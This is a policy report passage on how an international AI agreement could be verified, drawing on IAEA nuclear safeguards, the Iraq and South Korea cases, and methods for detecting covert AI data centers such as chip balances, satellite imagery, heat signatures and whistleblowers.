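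An authority with its own budget would not have to ask a sponsoring department for money. CAISSI's $10 million would pay for 20 senior AI engineers at $500,000 each, with nothing left for computers. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The NRC gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and an AI authority could charge a fee for each declared chip. The fee would make the authority less dependent on ministers but give it a financial interest in the industry's growth.

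A legal duty to report to the inspectorate would help honest officials most. An official who wants to report an awkward finding could tell colleagues that the law requires it, instead of having to persuade them that it is worth the trouble. The duty would need a deadline and a clear trigger, such as any training run above a stated size, because an official can interpret a duty to report "significant" activity very narrowly.

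With staff protections, the inspectorate might hear from people below the leadership. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press about CAISSI insisted on anonymity to protect current staff, so people close to the center evidently fear retaliation. Sugaoka's case shows that whistleblowers need their identities protected as well as their jobs, so the inspectorate would need a way to receive reports without giving their names to the national authority.

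### What would survive a secrecy order

Suppose the president classifies a training run that the agreement requires the United States to declare, and orders the national authority to keep it secret.

| Remedy | Effect after the order |
|---|---|
| Separate ministry | The order binds the new ministry too |
| Fixed term | An official can refuse and keep the job for a while, if courts enforce the term |
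| Own budget | None |
| Legal duty to report | The duty conflicts with the order, and a court may have to choose |
| Protected staff | Staff can warn Congress or an internal watchdog, but need explicit legal permission to tell the inspectorate |

The legal duty has the best chance if the statute says it overrides classification, but the outcome would still be uncertain. In 1988 the Supreme Court described the president's authority over national-security information as coming primarily from the Constitution, so a president could argue that Congress cannot order him to give secrets to foreigners. Congress also might not try to impose such a duty. In the chemical weapons statute, it let the president refuse inspections.

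A narrower duty might be harder to override. A named official could be required to sign a statement each year that the declaration is complete to the best of her knowledge. American securities law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports. A secrecy order can forbid the official to mention the training run, but ordering her to sign a statement she knows is false goes further, and she could refuse without revealing any secret. The inspectorate would notice the missing signature and could look for the reason by other means.

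The government could replace an official who refuses to sign with someone willing to, though doing so suddenly just before the deadline would look suspicious. Keeping her from ever learning about the training run would work better, because she would then sign in good faith.

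## How nuclear inspectors check a state's own accounts

IAEA inspectors compare a state's nuclear accounts with evidence from other sources, such as their own measurements and other governments' export notices. They do this because an official can sign a false declaration in good faith, so a signature is weak evidence that the figures are correct.

The rules for countries without nuclear weapons follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 7 requires that the IAEA be able to verify the findings of the state's accounting system, partly through its own measurements. Paragraph 31 requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's system and avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily. The IAEA therefore works much like a financial auditor, who leaves the bookkeeping to the company but counts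 some of the stock.

### Checking the books against the material

States divide their nuclear plants into areas where they can measure everything that enters and leaves. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 200 and ships 180. Its books should then show 520. If the staff count 517, three kilograms are "material unaccounted for".

A small difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is normal, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to the pipes. The IAEA has to report the margin of error along with the missing amount. If the margin is five kilograms, measurement error could account for a three-kilogram gap, but if it is one kilogram, the same gap needs an explanation.

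An authority could falsely report that the plant holds 520 kilograms. To catch this, inspectors have to examine the material. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they count fuel assemblies and containers, measure some of them, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records. They can also obtain duplicate samples and check the calibration of the plant's instruments, since an inaccurate scale would make false records look correct.

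Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. An intact seal on a plutonium container indicates that nobody has opened it, so inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. But the state must first agree to the seals and any equipment the IAEA wants to install.

As in chemical inspections, the state can reject individual inspectors and send escorts with the rest, but the escorts may not delay them. Routine inspections are limited to agreed points in each plant. INFCIRC/153 also caps the time inspectors can spend at a plant, at 50 inspector-days a year for a power reactor.

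Within these caps, the IAEA may inspect less where the state's accounting system works well. It considers whether the state's figures match the agency's own measurements, and how independent plant operators are of that system. This gives governments a reason to keep good accounts, but it could also reward an authority that keeps excellent accounts of its declared plants while hiding another.

In two regions, a body that no single government controls also checks the accounts. *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) identifies these bodies as the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and an accounting agency shared by Brazil and Argentina. Under the South American arrangement, inspectors from each country visit the other's plants, and they have little reason to help the other country hide plutonium.

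### Choosing sites at random

Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they rely partly on random selection. Suppose a state declares 40 sites and has falsified its figures for two of them. Inspectors choose eight sites at random, which leaves 32 unvisited. The chance that the first falsified site escapes a visit is 32/40. If it does, 31 of the other 39 sites are also unvisited, so the chance that the second escapes too is 31/39. The chance that the inspectors visit at least one falsified site is therefore:

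1 − (32 × 31)/(40 × 39) ≈ 36%

More visits improve the odds, but each extra visit adds less than the one before:

| Sites inspected out of 40 | Chance of visiting at least one falsified site |
|---|---|
| 8 | 36% |
| 12 | 52% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 27 | 90% |

Inspectors can visit a falsified site without detecting the falsification. If they notice it only half the time, eight visits give them about a 19 percent chance of catching the state.

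If the state keeps falsifying its figures for the same two sites, inspectors who choose eight sites at random each year have about a 90 percent chance of visiting at least one of those two within five years. A fixed rotation would cover all 40 sites in the same period, but the state could work out which sites came next and correct its figures in time.

Advance notice creates a similar problem. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice before a routine inspection of a plant with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week elsewhere. INFCIRC/153 also lets it carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

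All these calculations start from the state's own list, so inspecting all 40 sites on it would reveal nothing about a forty-first that the state had not declared.

### Matching exports with imports

Trade records can reveal something that a state left off its list. Before a state exports more than a small amount of safeguarded nuclear material, it must tell the IAEA what it is sending, where and when, normally at least two weeks before preparation of the shipment begins. Inspectors may then measure and seal the material. The importing state sends its own notice, and inspectors may examine the shipment again during unpacking.

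A national authority that wanted to hide an import of nuclear material from inspectors would also need the exporter's government to stay silent. Inspectors could similarly check declarations of computing power against records of AI chip sales.

UN inspectors used trade records to test Iraq's account of its biological weapons. The Security Council had created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the 1991 Gulf War to dispose of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM (1997) reported in October that Iraq had not declared all the imports the inspectors knew about, including imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. The medium Iraq could not account for was enough to make more than three times as much anthrax as Iraq admitted making.

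Matching works less well for material that a state produces at home, because no foreign government has a record of it. It also fails if the buyer and seller agree to lie.

### How Iraq changed nuclear inspections

Before the Gulf War, Iraq had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and also a secret nuclear weapons program. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, in buildings close to the ones inspectors visited. Inspectors had no right to enter the neighboring buildings during routine inspections.

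INFCIRC/153 allowed a "special inspection" of places outside routine inspections if the IAEA considered the state's information inadequate. But the IAEA had to consult the state first, and if they disagreed, the question went to the IAEA's governing board. An inspector also needed some reason for suspicion, which was hard to find when most of the information came from the state.

The IAEA's Director General reported in August 1991 that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes how the discoveries in Iraq led to a five-year review of safeguards. The IAEA's staff separated the new measures they could already take from those that required more legal authority. Governments dropped some ideas, including a proposal to verify certain imports. The rest became the basis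 for the Additional Protocol, which governments negotiated in 1996 and 1997.

The protocol requires states to declare more of the activities that surround nuclear material, such as fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of specialized equipment. It also allows inspectors to take environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces to collect tiny particles. A state with a secret enrichment plant must then hide the research behind it, the factory that made its parts and any particles left on surfaces, while keeping its declarations about all of these consistent.

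### Evaluating the state as a whole

The IAEA also began to judge each state's nuclear program as a whole, in a process called state evaluation. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information used in this process: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, such as scientific papers, news and reports by other governments. Analysts compare the streams and reach conclusions about each state roughly once a year.

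A state might declare no enrichment research while its scientists publish papers on uranium lasers and one of its companies orders unusual vacuum pumps. Each fact may have an innocent explanation, but together they would give inspectors a reason to ask for a visit.

IAEA analysts search public material through a database that collects new items twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Software predicts how relevant each item is, and an analyst responsible for that country confirms or discards it. According to Krawec, this review takes an analyst between five minutes and an hour a day.

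By the end of 2019, the IAEA had designed individual inspection approaches for 131 states. These states held 97 percent of the nuclear material under safeguards in countries with comprehensive agreements, according to the IAEA (2020). In 2019 the agency also expanded internal peer review of its evaluations, a useful precaution because analysts can become attached to a theory about a country.

Comparing streams of information helps most when the state cannot control them all. As an invented example, suppose each of three independent streams has a 30 percent chance of revealing a hidden site. The chance that at least one reveals it is about 66 percent. If the national authority can keep the evidence out of two of them, the chance falls to 30 percent. For the same reason, a second document from the same ministry adds little.

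### What South Korea's authority knew

Environmental sampling helped reveal South Korea's undeclared experiments. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes one experiment in which scientists in Seoul irradiated a small fuel assembly, dissolved it in April and May 1982, and tried to separate plutonium. South Korea's inventory of 31 May 1982 still listed the assembly as being in the reactor. The next year, South Korea reported it as discarded fuel that had never been irradiated.

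The assembly contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of the amount the IAEA associates with one bomb. Samples from the site still revealed two suspicious particles in November 1997. The IAEA treated the result cautiously because the technique was new there. It raised the matter with South Korea in December 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation until March 2004, after more samples had confirmed the first result.

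In August 2004, South Korea's government disclosed that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had produced only 0.2 grams, enriched to about 10 percent on average, but some of it reached 77 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The uranium came from imported phosphate ore, so inspectors had no ordinary uranium import to trace.

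The IAEA asked to visit KAERI's laser center in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. South Korea admitted inspectors in March 2004 but did not let them take environmental samples, and it still maintained that the laser program used no nuclear material.

South Korea said that its government had not known of or authorized the experiments. It told the IAEA that only KAERI's president had approved the laser work, which involved about 14 scientists. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that KAERI did not tell the science ministry until late June 2004, so the ministry had unknowingly broken its duty to report the work. Dawn's *South Korea made near bomb-grade uranium*, a Reuters-based story from November 2004, said that the IAEA was still trying to verify the government's denial.

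The refused visits cast doubt on the denial, but the refusals could have been innocent. The IAEA had requested the visits on a voluntary basis before South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect, and officials may have wanted to protect valuable laser technology. They may also have asked KAERI about uranium and received a false answer. The government itself disclosed the laser enrichment, although by then inspectors had wider access and might have discovered it anyway.

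The authority has a weaker claim to ignorance about the plutonium. It presumably knew from December 1999 that inspectors had found something they could not explain. It had more than four years to question the scientists, but it may not have tried very hard. The public evidence does not show whether officials knew the explanation or avoided learning it.

The IAEA listed South Korea's reporting failures without needing to settle this, because the state was responsible for reporting. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that IAEA inspectors found no evidence that South Korea was pursuing a weapons program. But the inspectors could not confirm how much uranium metal the country had made, because KAERI had dismantled the laboratories in 1994.

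If inspectors had checked only whether the ministry copied KAERI's figures correctly, they might have found nothing wrong. Since 2004, the IAEA has offered to advise governments on their accounting systems (IAEA, 2021). This could help a ministry that wants to know what its laboratories are doing, but it is available only on request.

### Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate

In Iraq, UN inspectors from UNSCOM found false figures that came from the National Monitoring Directorate, the government agency that dealt with them, rather than from the sites. The Directorate collected data from places with equipment that could make weapons, such as chemical plants, breweries and university laboratories, and sent declarations to the inspectors.

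UNSCOM regularly monitored more than 300 of these sites. In its April report, UNSCOM (1997) blamed the Directorate for problems with Iraq's declarations. Inspectors had "often discovered" that a site had given the Directorate accurate information, which somebody manipulated before UNSCOM received it.

FAS's *National Monitoring Directorate* (1998) repeats this finding almost word for word, so it is not separate confirmation. According to the page, the Directorate's escorts also often interrupted interviews and told staff to give wrong information or not to answer. Iraq had also instructed sites not to admit inspectors unless someone from the Directorate was present.

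UNSCOM's October report was more cautious about the figures. It described instances in which the Directorate had "apparently manipulated" information from sites, as well as missing keys, equipment moved without notice, and attempts to hide things after inspectors arrived. The number of incidents was "relatively small" compared with more than 700 inspections in six months, but inspectors could count only the incidents they had noticed.

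Inspectors can catch this kind of manipulation by comparing a site's records with the authority's declaration. But if the Directorate had ordered sites to keep false records, those records would have matched its declaration. In South Korea, the false account seems to have begun at the research institute, and particles from the site exposed it. An inspectorate therefore needs the site's records, the authority's declaration and physical evidence to test both.

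UNSCOM could make such comparisons partly because, after Iraq lost a war, the Security Council had given it the right to go anywhere at any time. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, says these powers are unlikely to be a model for future inspections. An AI inspectorate that governments joined voluntarily would probably have far less access.

Iraq's deception also made its true statements harder to believe. UNMOVIC recounts that inspectors, especially those dealing with biological weapons, moved beyond checking declarations and began to work more like forensic investigators. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons, along with records, and then struggled to prove that the weapons were gone. After the American-led invasion in 2003, searchers found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The inspectors had good reason to distrust Iraq's accounts,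 but gaps in them did not prove that weapons still existed.

### Applying the IAEA's methods to AI

Krawec examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses in state evaluation and looks for an AI equivalent of each, considering model development and computing power separately. For each tool, she asks how technically difficult it would be, whether several countries would have to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and how soon they could start.

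She discusses three of the tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | A public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High feasibility |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra disclosures by AI companies, such as incident reports and test results | Medium feasibility |
| Itemized inventory of nuclear material | A confidential list of the hardware in a data center | Low feasibility |

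The public database rates highest because independent researchers could build it without permission from a government or a company. The hardware list rates lowest because it would need an international body with the power to demand it.

These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how well it would expose a state that lies. Voluntary reports are fairly easy to arrange, but a laboratory with a secret government contract could leave that work out. The hardware list would be much harder to arrange, but it would give inspectors equipment to count. Krawec acknowledges that the database would be incomplete. It might still prompt useful questions. In South Korea, public information prompted an IAEA inquiry that led the government, in October 2004, to declare an old chemical enrichment experiment.

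Krawec's study compares tools on paper and does not test them on an AI company or a data center. Even if each tool has an equivalent, the whole system might not work as well, since even a correct list of AI chips does not show what the chips computed.

Nuclear operators report their inventories through their state, but under her proposal AI companies would send their hardware lists directly to the international body. If the national authority also had to declare the hardware, inspectors could compare the two reports, much as UNSCOM compared site data with the Directorate's declarations. A government could defeat the comparison by leaving machines out of its own declaration and ordering the company to omit them too.

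## Evidence of AI activity that a national authority does not control

When a government and a company both omit machines from their reports, inspectors can discover those machines only through sources the government does not control, such as a foreign chip factory, a satellite company or an engineer who has left the country.

Baker and colleagues point out that a state planning to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it, so a verification system is only about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would detect nine in ten secret training runs at declared sites but only one in ten covert data centers, the state would build a covert data center.

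Six kinds of evidence could reveal one:

| Evidence | What it measures | Who could falsify or block it | Smallest site it might reveal | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Chips made and who bought them | Sellers, resellers, buyers with front companies | None directly; it shows a national shortfall | Companies keep the records, but no inspectorate collects them |
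| Other suppliers | Orders for generators, cooling and building work | Suppliers, or a government that seals permits | Mostly large sites | Researchers use it now |
| Satellite images | Buildings and outdoor equipment | The host state, by hiding the equipment | About 10 megawatts (MW) if nobody hides it | Researchers use it now |
| Power and heat | Electricity used and heat released | The power company or the host state | About 10 MW, though some factories look similar | Meters are old; sharp thermal images are new |
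| Whistleblowers and defectors | What insiders know | The host state, by threats; the informant, by lying | No fixed minimum | Long record in other fields |
| Other states' intelligence | Messages, documents and agents' reports | The accusing state | Unknown to outsiders | Long record with weapons programs |

The 10 MW figure comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). About 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips use that much power. Researchers often give a site's size in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would match its computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* also compares eight sets of proposals for AI agreements and finds that they pay less attention to detecting hidden computing than to monitoring known sites. Six of the eight include satellites and five include whistleblower protection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that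 deliberately makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions, includes both.

### Chip production and sales records

Only a few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. TSMC makes most of the processors, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-speed memory. Inspectors could compare these suppliers' records with what a chip designer reports. If a designer reported making 900,000 chips with eight stacks of memory each, but the memory companies had sold it eight million stacks, the designer might have made another 100,000 chips without reporting them. Some of the extra stacks could also be faulty or in storage.

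*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. It argues that even classified government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

Researchers have already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They attribute another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million untraced. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The true maximum is probably much lower,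 because one state would have to own nearly all the untraced chips to have a cluster that large.

Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory until their destruction by having inspectors check the location and owner of a random sample. New chips could also report their location by timing messages to servers around the world, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

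A government can pressure domestic companies much more easily than foreign ones. Washington might persuade Nvidia to leave a sale out of its records, but it would also need TSMC in Taiwan and SK Hynix in South Korea to adjust theirs. Records are less reliable for chips sold through resellers, since a front company can buy chips in one country and pass them on in another.

### A chip balance

A chip balance compares the chips a state has received with the chips it can account for. The numbers here are invented:

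| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Delivered, according to foreign sellers | 1,000,000 |
| Declared by the state and counted by inspectors | 940,000 |
| Documented as scrapped or resold | 30,000 |
| Missing | 30,000 |

The missing chips would use about 42 MW, at 1.4 kW each including servers and cooling. That is roughly as much power as 38,000 American homes use.

The chips might not really be missing. Some deliveries may still be in transit, and a reseller may have recorded the same sale twice. Let the balance have a standard error of 15,000 chips. This means that for a perfectly honest state, the result would still be more than 15,000 chips away from zero about a third of the time. The inspectorate therefore has to choose how large a shortfall will trigger an alarm:

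| Alarm if at least this many chips appear to be missing | False alarm for an honest state | Chance of missing a real diversion of 30,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 16% | 16% |
| 25,000 | 5% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 2% | 50% |
| 45,000 | 0.1% | 84% |

With the alarm threshold set at 30,000 chips, an inspectorate that checked 50 honest states a year would expect to wrongly suspect about one of them, and it would still miss half of 30,000-chip diversions. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better records reduce both. If better records brought the standard error down to 5,000 chips and the threshold were set at 15,000, each error would occur about 0.1 percent of the time.

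An alarm justifies questions but does not prove a violation. If inspectors initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that the state was hiding 30,000 chips and a 90 percent chance that it was hiding none, a measured shortfall of 30,000 should raise the chance that it is hiding them to about 45 percent, which still leaves an innocent explanation slightly more likely.

A state could instead divert 10,000 chips a year. If inspectors checked each year's deliveries separately, with the same standard error and an alarm threshold of 30,000 chips, the chance of an alarm over three years would be only about 25 percent, so they should also keep a running total.

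Whether 30,000 missing chips matter depends on how much computation the agreement allows for training. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. If the missing chips were H100s working at 40 percent of that rate, they would pass a limit of 10²⁵ operations in five days and a limit of 10²⁷ in 16 months. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include both limits. In three months, a state could exceed the lower limit with about 1,600 chips, far too few for this balance to detect. Exceeding the higher limit in the same time would take about 160,000 chips, which the balance would almost certainly show as missing.

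The national authority could also falsify the third line of the balance. If it certified that the country had scrapped 60,000 chips instead of 30,000, the shortfall would disappear. Inspectors should therefore count a chip as scrapped only if they have seen its remains or checked its serial number, and as resold only if the buyer's country confirms the sale.

### Other suppliers, customs and banks

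A large data center needs generators, cooling equipment, a grid connection and builders, and arranging these produces paperwork. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers use that paperwork to estimate the size of AI data centers. American sites usually need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute, and the permit lists the generators and their capacity. Builders and grid operators sometimes publish details as well.

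A government could exempt a secret site from ordinary permits or keep its permits off public websites. It would have less control over a foreign company that supplied the site's cooling equipment, although that company might not know what its customer was building.

Baker and colleagues treat suppliers' records as supplementary evidence because a determined state could get around them. But the state's efforts to do so might leave other evidence. For example, a state that put a data center underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and an employee there could report it.

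Customs and banking records can reveal purchases of AI hardware before a site opens. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for surges in chip imports that exceed the needs of a region's declared sites. It also suggests that banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering. A state could try to evade these checks by using shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips.

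Outside researchers have already found reason to question Chinese figures. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the commercial intelligence firm Strider and the American think tank SCSP, identifies more than 750 exaflops of projected computing capacity in China, well above official targets. It also finds that at least 88 of the 856 organizations involved have documented ties to the Chinese military, defense companies or organizations under US sanctions. These findings would give inspectors useful leads, but a country can exceed its targets without hiding anything, and some of the projected capacity may never be built.

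### Satellite images

A state can use its own satellites and other remote sensing, known as national technical means, to check another state's compliance without that state's permission. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could also forbid states to interfere with these means, following the model of the American-Russian START treaties on nuclear arms.

Private researchers can now do some of the same work with commercial images. Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: outdoor cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Its researchers then count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much power the computers use. At one Google building in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter-wide fans, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly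 the figure given in a permit.

Other estimates are less accurate. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. It first put a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin at an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because its researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Power is even harder to estimate for standard Amazon data centers because they have no obvious outdoor cooling fans, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

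To estimate the number of chips from a site's power, researchers also have to know or guess which chips it contains. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site had the computing power of 199,000 H100s in September 2026, based on four kinds of Google chip that Epoch AI believes are there. If an authority declared 180,000, the difference would be too small to prove anything, but it would need to explain a declaration of 50,000.

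As of 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent. This figure is not the chance of discovering a covert data center, because Epoch AI mostly learns of sites from news reports and company announcements before looking for them in the images, and a government would presumably not announce a secret site. In Mississippi, for example, Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County before they searched the county for recently cleared land.

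The smaller the site, the less unusual it looks. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what happens to the cooling equipment:

- At 10,000 H100s, the site needs large cooling towers or water-cooled machinery, which are rare on a building of only about 2,000 square meters.
- At 1,000 H100s, it can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket.
- At 100 H100s, everything fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

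Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It recognized every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and a good intelligence agency may do better, but nobody was trying to hide those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried to hide a data center might conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult. The 42 MW of missing chips in the balance would fall within this range.

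### Power and heat

Most businesses use less electricity at night, while a data center's use hardly changes. A constant load of 10 MW should therefore be visible in a power company's records. However, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A covert data center could be disguised as one, so inspectors would need a reason other than its power use to look inside.

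Electricity records are also among the easiest for a government to falsify, especially if it owns the power company. Foreign spies might obtain the true figures, but a site could avoid the grid altogether. Wasil and colleagues mention that a data center could be put inside a power plant. Scher and Thiergart note that American naval reactors can each supply tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so a navy could power a site without an electricity company.

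Heat is harder to falsify because all the electricity that chips use eventually becomes heat. Until recently, commercial thermal images were too blurry to be much use. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 meters, which the company says can show when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before any announcement. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a SatVu image that showed which parts of a site were active and which were dormant.

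Such images could contradict a declaration about a known site as well as reveal a new one. If an authority declared that half of a data center was empty, but the images showed hot chillers on the roof above that half, inspectors would have a good reason to visit. However, SatVu is promoting its own product, and its published examples are not sites that anyone was trying to hide. A state that wanted to hide a data center could build it underground or pump its heat into a lake or the sea.

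### Whistleblowers and defectors

An engineer can reveal a site that satellites could not distinguish from a supermarket. The engineer may also know what the site's chips are used for, which a thermal image cannot show.

Many people work on a frontier model. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers named: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. If each of 287 people had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would report it would be 76 percent. With only 40 people, it would fall to 18 percent.

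The real chance of a leak could be much lower, because a government can choose the people least likely to talk and watch them closely. AI could make this easier by doing more of the engineering, which would leave a smaller team to choose and watch. People would still have to build the site and maintain the machines.

A whistleblower program that offers only a telephone number may not help an employee whose calls the government monitors. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet staff in person, so that an employee with something to report doesn't have to arrange a suspicious appointment. Employees could also see, in confidence, some of what their employer declared, since an engineer can't report a false chip count without knowing what the declaration says. These measures need the state's cooperation and will not reach staff at sites inspectors don't know about.

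Paying whistleblowers may also help. The SEC, the American financial regulator, gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people shared $83 million after reporting the bank Merrill Lynch, which settled for $415 million. An AI inspectorate probably could not fine a major power, so it would need another way to fund rewards. It would also have to offer some whistleblowers a safe country to live in, since revealing a classified program is a crime almost everywhere.

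Defectors have both helped and misled weapons inspectors. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed UN inspectors a large store of hidden documents and blamed him for hiding them. Another Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States presented his story to the UN Security Council in 2003. An informant may want asylum, money or revenge, so inspectors should look for details they can check, such as an address, a supplier's name or a chip's serial number.

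### Intelligence from other states

Foreign intelligence agencies already intercept messages, break into computers and recruit agents without the host state's consent, so an AI agreement would not need to create this capability. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of discovering them itself.

The same paper suggests that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each would want to expose the other. This is plausible while the two are rivals. It would fail if both had secret programs and preferred not to start a dispute about them.

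A government that has found a covert data center may keep quiet to protect an informant, as it might with a secret chemical laboratory. It could reduce the risk to the informant by giving the inspectorate only the site's coordinates. Inspectors could then buy satellite images, look for permits and reach their own conclusion without learning the source. But the government might prefer to keep watching the site, or to break into its computers, rather than have inspectors close it.

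Inspectors also have to consider that the accuser may be wrong or lying. An allegation from a rival deserves less weight than the same allegation from a friendly state with nothing to gain, and neither should be enough for a finding if nobody else can check it.

### Combining the evidence

Suppose that satellite images have a 30 percent chance of revealing a covert data center, sales records a 40 percent chance and whistleblowers a 20 percent chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34 percent, so the chance that at least one reveals the site is about 66 percent.

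As with the IAEA's streams of information, the figure falls if the authority can influence the evidence. How far depends on what it can do:

| Situation | Chance that at least one reveals the site |
|---|---|
| The three are independent | 66% |
| The authority halves each chance separately | 39% |
| Half the time, the authority blocks all three | 33% |

These numbers are invented, but differences like these can determine whether a government is deterred. In the earlier illustration of when concealment is worthwhile, a government with a military AI program was deterred only if its chance of getting caught exceeded 50 percent. Three kinds of evidence would be enough to deter it if they were independent, but not if they were under the authority's influence.

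Pieces of evidence that look independent may share a source. A newspaper report, an entry in a public database and a foreign government's warning could all rely on one former employee, and would then all repeat any mistake that person made. Inspectors should therefore trace each piece of evidence to its source before counting it separately.

Using more sources of evidence also produces more false alarms. If each of the three sources has a 5 percent chance of wrongly implicating an honest state, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. An inspectorate could wait until two of the three sources indicated a violation, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm to less than 1 percent, but it would then detect the covert data center only about 21 percent of the time. A sensible compromise would be to question the state when one source raises a suspicion and accuse it only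 when a second source supports that suspicion.

### How a state could still avoid detection

Foreign sales records don't cover chips that a state makes itself. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. But a state could understate the output of a known factory. Many chips fail their tests, and only the manufacturer knows how many. If a factory made 500,000 chips and reported that 40 percent worked when the true figure was 50 percent, it could hide 50,000 working chips. Inspectors would have to watch the testing as well as count the finished chips.

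Chips sold before an agreement took effect are another problem, because better tracking of new chips would not reveal where the old ones went. Engineers could design new chips to stop working properly unless someone renewed a license, which would make them useless in a covert data center, but the old chips would keep working. This problem should shrink as old chips wear out or become outdated, although a state could do a lot with them in the first few years.

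A state can also rent computing abroad, which would not appear in its own chip balance. The Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips at a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Such deals are legal under current US law, and the parties don't have to hide them. The chips would appear in Japan's balance, so inspectors would need to know who is renting them as well as where they are.

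The missing chips, which use 42 MW in total, would be much harder to find if the state divided them among six sites, each with 5,000 chips using about 7 MW. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of that size, and that a government would accept the extra cost of training one model across many sites. But each site would need its own builders and maintenance staff. If each site had an independent 10 percent chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 47 percent chance of finding at least one. Smaller sites would help the state more against satellites than against whistleblowers, and the chips would still be missing from the balance.

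More efficient algorithms may weaken all this evidence over time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year, and that the work chips do per watt grows by 60% each year. If both trends held for two years and the state could obtain new chips, it could use less than 2 MW to match what the 42 MW site had achieved. A site that size would probably look like any other commercial building in a satellite image.

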